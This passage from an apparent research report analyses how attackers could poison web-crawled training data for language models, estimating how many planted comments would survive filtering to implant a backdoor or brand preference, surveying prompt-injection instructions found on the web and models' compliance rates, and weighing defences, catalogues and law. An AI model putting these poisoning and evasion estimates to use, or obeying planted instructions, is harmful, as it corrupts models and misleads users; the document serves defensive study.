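The results for ordinary pages are probably the better guide to how often planted comments survive filtering, because a comment of 37.5 words has little influence on how a filter judges a whole page. Graf and colleagues found some evidence for this. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and the comments didn't survive significantly more often. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted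 ones.

An attacker might need fewer comments by choosing pages that have passed the filters before, which can be found because the makers of open datasets publish their data and filtering tools. If the crawler collected all of those pages again and they all passed again, comments could be lost only during text extraction, and about 350 would be enough. Nobody has tested this, and it would be harder against a company that keeps its data secret.

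The table shows how these assumptions change the estimate. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest of HalfLife's figures.

| Assumption | Random pages needed for 250 documents | Comments needed |
|---|---|---|
| HalfLife's own figures | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Attacker uses only pages that don't require an account | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Spam protection stops nine comments in ten (invented figure) | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
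| Filters keep 15.3% of pages, as C4's did | 67,000 | 2,300 |
| Filters keep 8.7%, as FineWeb's did | 120,000 | 4,000 |
| Filters keep 0.2%, as DCLM-baseline's did | 5.1 million | 170,000 |
| Attacker picks pages that will pass the filters | Not applicable | 350 |

The number of comments varies by a factor of about 500, so 6,300 is best treated as one scenario among several. Graf and colleagues think automated software could handle between 100,000 and a million pages. If so, even 170,000 comments might be feasible, but their estimate is in pages and leaves out the cost of accounts, internet addresses and evading spam filters.

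The estimate also depends on the language filter, which removed about 60 percent of the pages that reached it. A developer who trains a model on many languages would keep more of those pages. Graf and colleagues also warn that smaller languages may be easier targets, because a given number of comments makes up a larger share of the text available in that language.

Zhang and colleagues made the only check of this kind of estimate against a real dataset. Their copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0 percent of the archived pages from the Nepenthes tarpit. One crawl had captured 34 of those pages, so about one should have reached FineWeb, which matches the single page they found there. This is encouraging, but a single page wouldn't have been surprising if the true rate had been a third as high or three times as high.

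### Whether 250 comments would be enough

The target of 250 is based on complete documents of about 1,700 tokens each. A comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens, and the model processes it together with an article and other people's comments.

If the total amount of planted text matters, 250 comments would provide about 3 percent of the text used in the backdoor experiment. Matching that amount would take about 8,400 comments in the finished dataset, and the attacker would have to post around 210,000 to get that many in. Fewer would be needed if the comments were longer, though moderators might be more likely to notice them. No experiment has tested whether short comments on otherwise ordinary pages can plant a backdoor.

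Defenders can make a similar calculation for attacks on brand preferences. About 520,000 tokens shifted the preference of the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested. To plant that many, an attacker would need roughly 10,000 comments in the dataset, which would mean posting about 260,000.

Some developers add another obstacle by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text, with 257 to 310 documents of each kind. They asked GPT-4o mini to rephrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained of the planted text.

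| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| The user's question repeated after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting almost eliminated the kind of gibberish text on which the figure of 250 is based. If a developer rewrote everything, an attacker would have to post about 530,000 comments instead of 6,300 to get 250 intact gibberish documents into the dataset. A developer who also trained on the original pages would lose much of this protection.

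Claims in plain language survived far better because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. However, instruction tuning mostly removed their effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models. An attacker therefore has to choose between a backdoor that is more likely to last but easier to remove from the data, and a claim that is more likely to reach the model but may have little lasting effect.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

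Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad spaces on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text ads. This suggests that automated advertising networks are a poor way to plant text in the archive, even though anyone with money can use them to place an ad on thousands of sites without asking the owners. In 92.9 percent of the spaces, the stored page contained only an empty container and the code that requests an ad when a visitor opens the page. Common Crawl doesn't run that code, so it never receives the ad.

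They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the code. Most of the ads appeared, but 75.9 percent of the ad spaces displayed a separate document inside a frame, which keeps the ad's text out of the surrounding page. Another 5.6 percent put text directly on the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two-thirds was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no ad, and the rest was stray code.

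HalfLife multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, so a route with almost no chance at one stage fails no matter how many pages it covers. The researchers left out sponsored articles and ads that a site sells directly, because the site's owner controls what appears. A paid article would probably survive text extraction, since it is part of the page, but an attacker would have to arrange each one with a publisher.

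### Counting the instructions already on the web

HalfLife estimates what an attacker could do, while *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) examines what people have already done. It reports a search for instructions aimed at AI systems in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites).

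Researchers collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and news reports, then swapped in alternative verbs and nouns to produce 3,963 search phrases. The search returned 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials, code samples or articles about prompt injection, so they grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. They kept 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages.

That is about 8 pages per million, roughly half the rate of hidden messages to AI in the GitHub census. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because a site owner can add the same instruction to every page at once. Counting pages therefore overstates how many people do this.

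To study the instructions' aims, the researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The numbers in the table add up to more than that because an instruction can have several aims.

| Aim | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system | 8,894 | Asking for random numbers instead of a summary |
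| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Forbidding AI training on the page |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | Asking bots to put a code phrase in a job application |
| Replacing the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | Asking for an unrelated piece of writing |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Asking for only positive reviews |
| Stealing data | 13 | Asking for the AI's private instructions |

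Most of this material seems to come from site owners who dislike AI crawlers, want to catch bots or are joking. Only 13 instructions were designed to steal data. The researchers classed disruption as an offensive aim, but many site owners probably see a request for random numbers as a way to protect their work.

In the Common Crawl sample, 80.6 percent of the instructions came from the sites' operators and 17.6 percent from people who supplied content such as job adverts. Only 220, or 1.8 percent, came from visitors' comments and similar posts. People could plant text on a large scale by commenting, but the census found little sign that they were using comments to give AI systems instructions.

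In the Common Crawl sample, 45 percent of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page itself. A pipeline that keeps only a page's main text discards these instructions before training, but an AI agent that receives the server's full response could still read them.

Even instructions that do reach a model rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models given plain text followed them most often, in 8 percent of trials. Plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

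The instructions tend to stay online for a long time. Of the pages that had a copy in the Internet Archive from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an instruction at that time. An estimate based only on new instructions would miss most of the material an AI agent could encounter.

### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a minimum. Their search could miss instructions that were disguised, worded in a new way or written in another language. It covered text but not images, and Common Crawl holds little from social media or pages that require a login. A site can also show an instruction to a particular AI agent and send ordinary crawlers a page without it.

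The search also misses planted text that contains no instructions. A false claim about a vaccine, a page from the Pravda network or a comment praising Citroën would not match any of the phrases. The low count is therefore not evidence that little poisoned training text exists.

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, messages to deter AI agents and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the totals, so the increase could be only a few pages.

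Google's researchers thought most of the attempts were unsophisticated. They argued that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and unrewarding because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out harmful actions. They expect more attacks now that AI agents can do more and attackers can use agents to automate their own work. This is a reason to repeat the count regularly, since an old estimate may become too low even if posting text gets no easier.

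A simple count of attacks ignores how much harm each could do, and one serious attempt may matter more than thousands of jokes. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses". The page's creators hid text on it to persuade AI ad-checking systems that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 ranks such attacks by the harm they would cause if they worked, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad-checking system in use.

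### Why borrowed text is never scarce

Defenders gain little from counting the text available for phishers to borrow, because a phisher needs only one passage per email. Even if every email used text from a different page, the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl could supply about 2,000 campaigns of a million emails each. But attackers can reuse a passage until filters start to recognise it.

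Public newsletter archives add almost nothing to the supply of attack material. If every archive closed, an attacker could still subscribe to newsletters, copy news articles or download a public dataset.

Attackers don't need to copy text from archives, because a language model can write harmless filler instead. Copied text may work better against some filters, but a small advantage wouldn't make archives essential, since attackers could send more emails to make up for it.

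The exception is text that resembles a particular person's mail, such as a real conversation between a target and a colleague. An attacker usually has to steal this kind of text, so protecting private correspondence can make attacks harder in a way that closing a newsletter archive can't.

Delivery is the scarce resource in ordinary phishing. The attacker needs domains and servers that mail systems accept, links that security companies haven't blocked, and recipients who believe the message. Defenders can block or shut down domains and links, and replacing them takes more time and money than replacing a paragraph. An attacker whose hidden passage is blocked only has to choose another, but the loss of one of the roughly 150 sender domains in the campaign Microsoft described could stop thousands of emails.

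The value of borrowed text to an attacker is the number of extra emails it gets delivered. Suppose an attacker sends a million emails and a filter blocks 99 percent, so 10,000 arrive. If padding the emails with archive text lowers the share blocked to 98 percent, 20,000 arrive. The padding doubles deliveries regardless of how large the archives are. To estimate the threat, a defender needs to know how many padded emails reach inboxes and how many of the same emails would have arrived without padding.

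### What MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy record

Security teams often start with public catalogues of attacks. *ATLAS* (2020), from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, lists techniques attackers can use against AI systems. It is still growing, and the July 2026 version gives each technique a maturity rating. The highest rating, "realized", is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

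Several ATLAS entries concern the supply of attack material. One describes attackers collecting public datasets, especially data that resembles what the target uses, much as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did with news articles and Usenet posts. ATLAS rates this entry "demonstrated", one step below the top rating. The entry on evading AI models has the top rating, but its examples are malware detection, network scanning and faces or voices faked by AI rather than padded email.

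ATLAS also gives the top rating to attackers' use of generative AI, including for writing phishing messages. This supports the argument that attackers can replace borrowed text, although the entry doesn't mention hidden filler.

For planted text, ATLAS describes how attackers can tamper with the public datasets that many AI projects rely on. It also describes a route that HalfLife doesn't cover, in which an attacker corrupts the labels that an outside company adds to a private dataset. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes an attacker who releases a poisoned copy of a well-known dataset and waits for developers to download it. This attacker controls all of the data and doesn't have to get past a crawler, but has to persuade developers to trust the copy.

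PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS material, lists the purchase of expired domains as a case study and labels it an exercise, meaning that researchers carried it out. It also lists limiting the release of datasets as a defence, since attackers learn about a model from data similar to its training data. Limiting releases could make it harder for attackers to choose pages that will pass a developer's filters, but it would not stop them from borrowing text, because they have too many other sources.

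These ATLAS entries don't include an attack's cost, the number of attackers who could carry it out or the amount of planted text that would survive filtering. A "realized" rating means that a technique has been used, but the rating is the same whether there was one incident or a million. Defenders have to look elsewhere for figures such as the $60 estimate for poisoning an image dataset and HalfLife's inclusion probability.

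The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories help a defender decide which probabilities to estimate. For instance, an attacker who can post comments but can't edit a dataset has to get through every stage of HalfLife. An attacker who knows the filters can skip many unsuitable pages. The taxonomy doesn't show how many people have the necessary access or what they would pay for it.

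Vassilev states in a slide presentation that poisoning about 0.001 percent of the data can cause failures and that large-scale poisoning is feasible. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.001 percent is 2.6 million tokens, or about 52,000 comments in the finished dataset. For one trained on 10 trillion, it is 100 million tokens, or 2 million comments. At HalfLife's rate, about 4 percent of posted comments reach the finished dataset, so the attacker would have to post 1.3 million comments to poison the smaller dataset and 50 million to poison the larger.

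## What archives and dataset curators are responsible for

Several parties handle text between its author and a model, and estimating how much planted text could reach the model doesn't settle which of them should keep it out. An archive hosts the text, a crawler operator such as Common Crawl copies it, a dataset curator such as the team behind FineWeb filters it, and a model developer trains on it. A mail filter vendor is involved only when the text appears in an email. Some organisations have several of these roles. Google, for example, runs a crawler, trains models and filters mail.

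### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can know | What it can change | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Very little about who copies the work | Whether the work is public | Fewer people can read it |
| Archive | Its traffic, its accounts and what people post | Speed limits, posting rules, moderation | Slower access, or having to register |
| Crawler operator | A page's address, code, links and earlier copies | Which pages to copy and how to label them | Gaps in the public record |
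| Dataset curator | All the text it keeps and how its filters score it | Sources and filters | Honest text disappears from the data |
| Model developer | The training data and how the finished model behaves | Data, later training, tests and safeguards | Higher costs and more refusals |
| Filter vendor | The malicious message itself | How the filter treats hidden text, links and senders | Legitimate mail goes missing |

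A party has more reason to act against an attack if it can recognise the attack, if acting would make a difference, and if honest users would lose little. By these criteria, an archive is much less responsible when an attacker copies its text than when an attacker adds text to it.

### When an attacker only copies

If Sublime Security had told a newsletter archive about the phishing email with the Adidas text, the archive could have deleted its copy of the text. But the attacker already had the passage and could easily have replaced it with another, so only the archive's ordinary readers would have lost anything. The archive also could not have identified the attacker among its readers beforehand.

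Terms of use do little to stop attackers. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* forbids using crawl data for illegal purposes, which include phishing, but a website's terms won't deter someone who is willing to commit fraud.

The filter vendor is far better placed than an archive to detect phishing, because it has the whole message and can compare the hidden text with the links and the sender. This is a strong argument that archives owe phishing victims very little.

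Archives owe something to the people whose writing they hold, and they can foresee that someone will try to copy all of it. AO3's experience in 2025 is an example. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, the website PaperDemon reported on 15 April that nyuuzyou had scraped writing and artwork from several sites. By 23 April, all the datasets had been deleted or disabled after copyright takedown notices, but nyuuzyou had already uploaded them again. Anyone who has downloaded the data can repost it after a takedown.

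Slowing down the copying is easy by comparison. To build the AO3 dataset, nyuuzyou checked 63.2 million work numbers. If the site had allowed each internet address one request per second (a hypothetical limit), this would have taken two years from one address, or about a week from 100. Few readers would notice such a limit, but it would deter casual scrapers more than determined ones.

Stricter blocking would harm innocent users. Claudia Rebaza, communications director of the Organization for Transformative Works, said in a statement quoted in techyes' *Ao3 fanfic spam comments ai writing* that blocking all automated traffic would break some screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people.

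It seems fair to expect an archive to limit bulk copying, act on takedown notices and let authors restrict their work. But these are duties to authors and would do almost nothing for phishing victims.

Archives of personal correspondence may have a stronger duty. A public mailing list shows who wrote each message, and often the writer's email address. An attacker can use this to imitate a reply to a particular person, and can't easily get the same material elsewhere. An archive could hide addresses from visitors who haven't logged in, and people who only want to read the discussion would lose little.

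### When an attacker plants text

A host has more responsibility when an attacker plants text, because the attacker needs the host to cooperate or at least fail to notice. The owner of a blog decides whether strangers can comment and can delete what they write. Deleting a newsletter that an attacker has already copied achieves nothing, but deleting a planted comment before a crawler arrives keeps it out of that crawl.

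Site owners already have a reason to remove comment spam, because it annoys their readers, but they have less reason to remove subtle attacks. A polite comment claiming that Citroëns are more comfortable than Renaults bothers nobody, and the owner of a gardening blog can't be expected to know that someone has posted similar comments on thousands of other sites. A dataset curator has all of those pages together and could spot the pattern.

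It is also hard to justify making volunteers and small site owners do most of the work. AI companies chose to train on other people's pages and make money from the result, while the site owners get nothing.

What an archive should exclude depends on its purpose. The Organization for Transformative Works aims for "maximum inclusivity of fanworks" and says AI-generated stories are part of what AO3 exists to preserve, though posting many of them in a short time may break its anti-spam rules. This policy is sensible for a fiction archive, but it means developers can't treat a story's presence on AO3 as evidence that a person wrote it or that it is suitable for training.

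Common Crawl took a similar view of spam in *November 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017), calling it "a valid object of research" and saying it shouldn't affect language processing as long as it made up a very low percentage of documents. It started penalising spam domains that month, mainly because clusters of spam links were causing technical problems and might have dominated later crawls.

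That reasoning holds for ordinary spam, since a small share of spam pages has little effect on a model. It applies less well to deliberate poisoning, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor even when they were a tiny share of the training data.

A historian studying Russian propaganda needs an archive that keeps Pravda pages, while a developer may want a model that was not trained on them. Filtering the pages out of the training data meets both needs, whereas removing them from the archive would help only the developer. This is a good reason to give dataset curators and developers most of the responsibility for what a model learns.

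The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that AI developers often neglect to filter Common Crawl's data carefully. Common Crawl deliberately does little curation, so developers usually train on a filtered version. But the filters behind popular versions are simple and often focus on pornography or leftover menu text, so many other kinds of problematic content remain. The foundation argues that Common Crawl and AI developers share the responsibility.

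Sharing is practical because many developers lack the resources to check the data themselves. DFRLab notes that smaller developers and those releasing open models are more likely to depend on public crawls and less likely to have rigorous quality controls. A label that the crawler's operator adds once can help all of them. In October 2025, Common Crawl added IBM's quality and topic labels to its data so that users could filter it more easily (*Announcing GneissWeb Annotations*, 2025). But well-written planted text may still score highly for quality.

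Filtering can also harm honest writers. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning from Birhane and other researchers that careless filters are "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences". A curator who removes every page on a contested subject may remove writing by the people most affected by it along with the propaganda.

### Openness as a defence

Researchers could measure many of the attacks in earlier sections only because the data was public. DFRLab counted Pravda pages by searching Common Crawl, which anyone can do. Zhang and colleagues could trace a tarpit page into FineWeb because both the crawl and the finished dataset were open. DFRLab had to infer Meta's training data for Llama from the model's output, and the results were much less conclusive.

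Researchers can also use public datasets to build filters. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) examines harmful content in web-scale datasets and how to filter it. According to the paper, earlier work on detecting misinformation and other harms focused on short texts and narrow categories, which makes it poorly suited to filtering whole web pages.

Archives of spam and phishing help defenders much more than attackers. Defenders need other people's spam to train and compare filters. Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer could also use such an archive to choose better words, but spammers already have plenty of spam of their own. The decision to publish is harder for collections of legitimate mail, because these give attackers vocabulary and passages they lack.

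Open curation pipelines also carry a risk, because an attacker can test planted text on the published filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues say nobody has yet established how much this helps, and it made no significant difference in their own rewriting experiment.

A developer could publish the data and most of the pipeline but keep one check secret. This would make it harder for attackers to test their attacks in advance, but it would also make the dataset harder for other researchers to reproduce.

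On present evidence, openness helps defenders more than attackers. Published audits of public data have found propaganda and planted pages, while the advantage to attackers is mostly hypothetical. The comparison is somewhat skewed, because attackers don't publish their successes.

### The measures that Graf and colleagues propose

Current pipelines evaluate each page as a whole, without distinguishing the article from the comments below it. Graf and colleagues suggest four ways to make planted comments less effective, three for dataset curators and one for websites. They tested none of these methods, so the cost estimates below are rough.

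Curators could remove comments before filtering pages, or filter comments separately and more strictly. This looks feasible for common comment software, because Graf and colleagues could already locate comments in stored pages well enough to replace them. It works less well on forums, where visitors wrote the whole page and their posts may include the best available answer to a technical question. A separate quality filter would keep more of these answers than removing all comments, but would also let through more well-written planted text.

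A curator could flag pages where anyone can post without an account and give them less weight. Measurements by Graf and colleagues imply that roughly 0.8 percent of crawled pages allow this, or about 17 million in the October 2026 crawl. Most developers would lose little by dropping all of these pages, though the dropped pages would mainly be blogs and other personal sites. An attacker could respond by registering accounts on the sites that require them.

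Curators can compare crawls of the same page over time and treat a comment as riskier if it is missing from one copy and present in the next. They could, for example, hold new comments back until they had stayed up for several months, so that moderators had time to delete the bad ones. This would do little on an abandoned blog, where nobody deletes anything and a planted comment eventually looks as old as the rest. It would also require at least two copies of each page, and Common Crawl doesn't return to every page regularly.

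Websites could require visitors to register before posting, limit how quickly they post, and use moderation tools that look for repetitive or unusual comments. Graf and colleagues point out that a few software makers could make a large difference. Of the 84,429 pages in their sample that took comments without an account, 66,541 (79 percent) used WordPress. A stricter default setting in WordPress could therefore protect many new sites whose owners don't know about data poisoning.

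Requiring registration makes comments harder to plant, but attackers can automate registration too. The requirement would also discourage honest visitors, particularly those who want to discuss their health or politics anonymously. Limits on posting speed seem a better first step for a small site, since ordinary visitors rarely post dozens of comments an hour.

All four measures deal with text that strangers add to someone else's page. They wouldn't have kept out the Pravda network or the Nepenthes tarpit, whose operators published on their own sites.

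### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains a binding rule on data poisoning, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err.

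The preamble to the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places the duty under Article 15 on the companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The article doesn't require an archive to moderate comments or a crawler to remove propaganda. It also doesn't cover ordinary mail filters, which aren't among the high-risk uses, even though evasion with borrowed text is the kind of attack it describes.

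Nobody has to comply with these requirements yet, because the European Union postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

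Even then, a provider may struggle to meet the duty. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model can't inspect the pages that model learned from. It can test the finished tool and ask the model's developer for assurances, but a test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the testers don't know the trigger.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that already apply. The amendment didn't suspend or delay them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to assess and reduce such risks and to protect the models against cyberattacks. Unlike Article 15, it doesn't mention data poisoning by name.

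Copyright law is binding too, though publishers and Common Crawl disagree about what it requires. In June 2026, the publishers' group DCN sent a legal letter accusing Common Crawl of having "flagrantly infringed" copyright by distributing protected work without permission. The group argued that publishers shouldn't have to opt out, Search Engine Land reported. News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* describes another letter demanding that Common Crawl prohibit AI uses of its archive and remove articles when publishers ask.

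These claims could protect authors, but they don't protect against poisoning, because an attacker who plants text wants crawlers to copy it. They might even make poisoning slightly easier by adding to the imbalance that *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* warns about.

### What governments only advise

The most detailed official advice on poisoned datasets is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by NSA, CISA and FBI with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is intended mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says these organisations are "encouraged" to review it. *AI Data Security* often uses "must", but it creates no legal duty.

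| Who the advice is for | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Curators of lists of web addresses | Publish hashes, revisit the pages regularly, and remove or flag anything that has changed |
| Collectors such as Wikipedia | Make the timing of snapshots harder to exploit |
| Organisations that use other people's data | Check and digitally sign the data on arrival, and consider requiring a certificate from the supplier |
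| Developers of foundation models | Filter out malicious and false material, and ideally publish evidence that the filters work |

The agencies are most cautious about web crawls. They advise organisations that can't examine crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice strictly. The agencies concede that it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering at this scale, and call such filtering a "best-effort endeavor".

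Certificates have a similar weakness. The agencies want suppliers to attest that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier that has never looked for planted text could honestly sign that. A certificate would be more useful if it described the supplier's checks and their results.

The agencies recommend adding clean data so that it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This advice also looks weaker after later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues. A developer shouldn't rely on it to remove a backdoor, though it may still help against a false claim.

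### What Common Crawl and GitHub say they will do

Archives set their own rules where the law doesn't reach. Common Crawl's *Frequently asked questions* describes a policy of putting "as few restrictions as possible" on the data, with terms meant chiefly to prevent abusive or illegal use. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), the organisation's executive director, denied an accusation in *The Atlantic* that it had lied to publishers. Skrenta said that the crawler doesn't log in to sites or go behind paywalls, obeys the file in which site owners list pages that crawlers should avoid, and acts on removal requests.

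He also explained that Common Crawl's stored files may still contain copies of a page when a search of its index finds none. A curator who reports a planted page therefore can't use the index to confirm that the page is gone.

Common Crawl also publishes a registry of sites whose owners have asked it not to crawl them, partly to warn people who use its older data. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, reported that the organisation was helping to develop a technical standard that would let site owners state how others may use their content. These efforts concern consent, but a similar registry of known planted pages could also help curators, though someone would have to decide what belonged on it and hear appeals.

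GitHub has gone further in saying what it won't host. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows users to publish attack code for research, because GitHub believes this benefits security overall. They may not use the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explains that earlier wording was broad enough to seem hostile to legitimate researchers.

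If criminals abuse research code very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring people to log in. It removes the code only as a last resort. It tries to contact the project's owners, keeps restrictions temporary where it can and allows appeals. It also recommends that researchers label dangerous material clearly and give a contact address for complaints. GitHub treats the npm registry, which it also runs, differently because developers use it to install software rather than to study it.

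These rules suit malware better than text aimed at AI systems. GitHub defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. A hidden comment with instructions for an agent to reveal an access token doesn't clearly fit that definition, and false documentation that leads a chatbot to recommend a scam address fits even less. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* also ban excessive automated bulk activity, which could cover someone who posts the same planted text in hundreds of projects. That ban would help less against a single carefully written bug report. Most of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were still online when they checked again.
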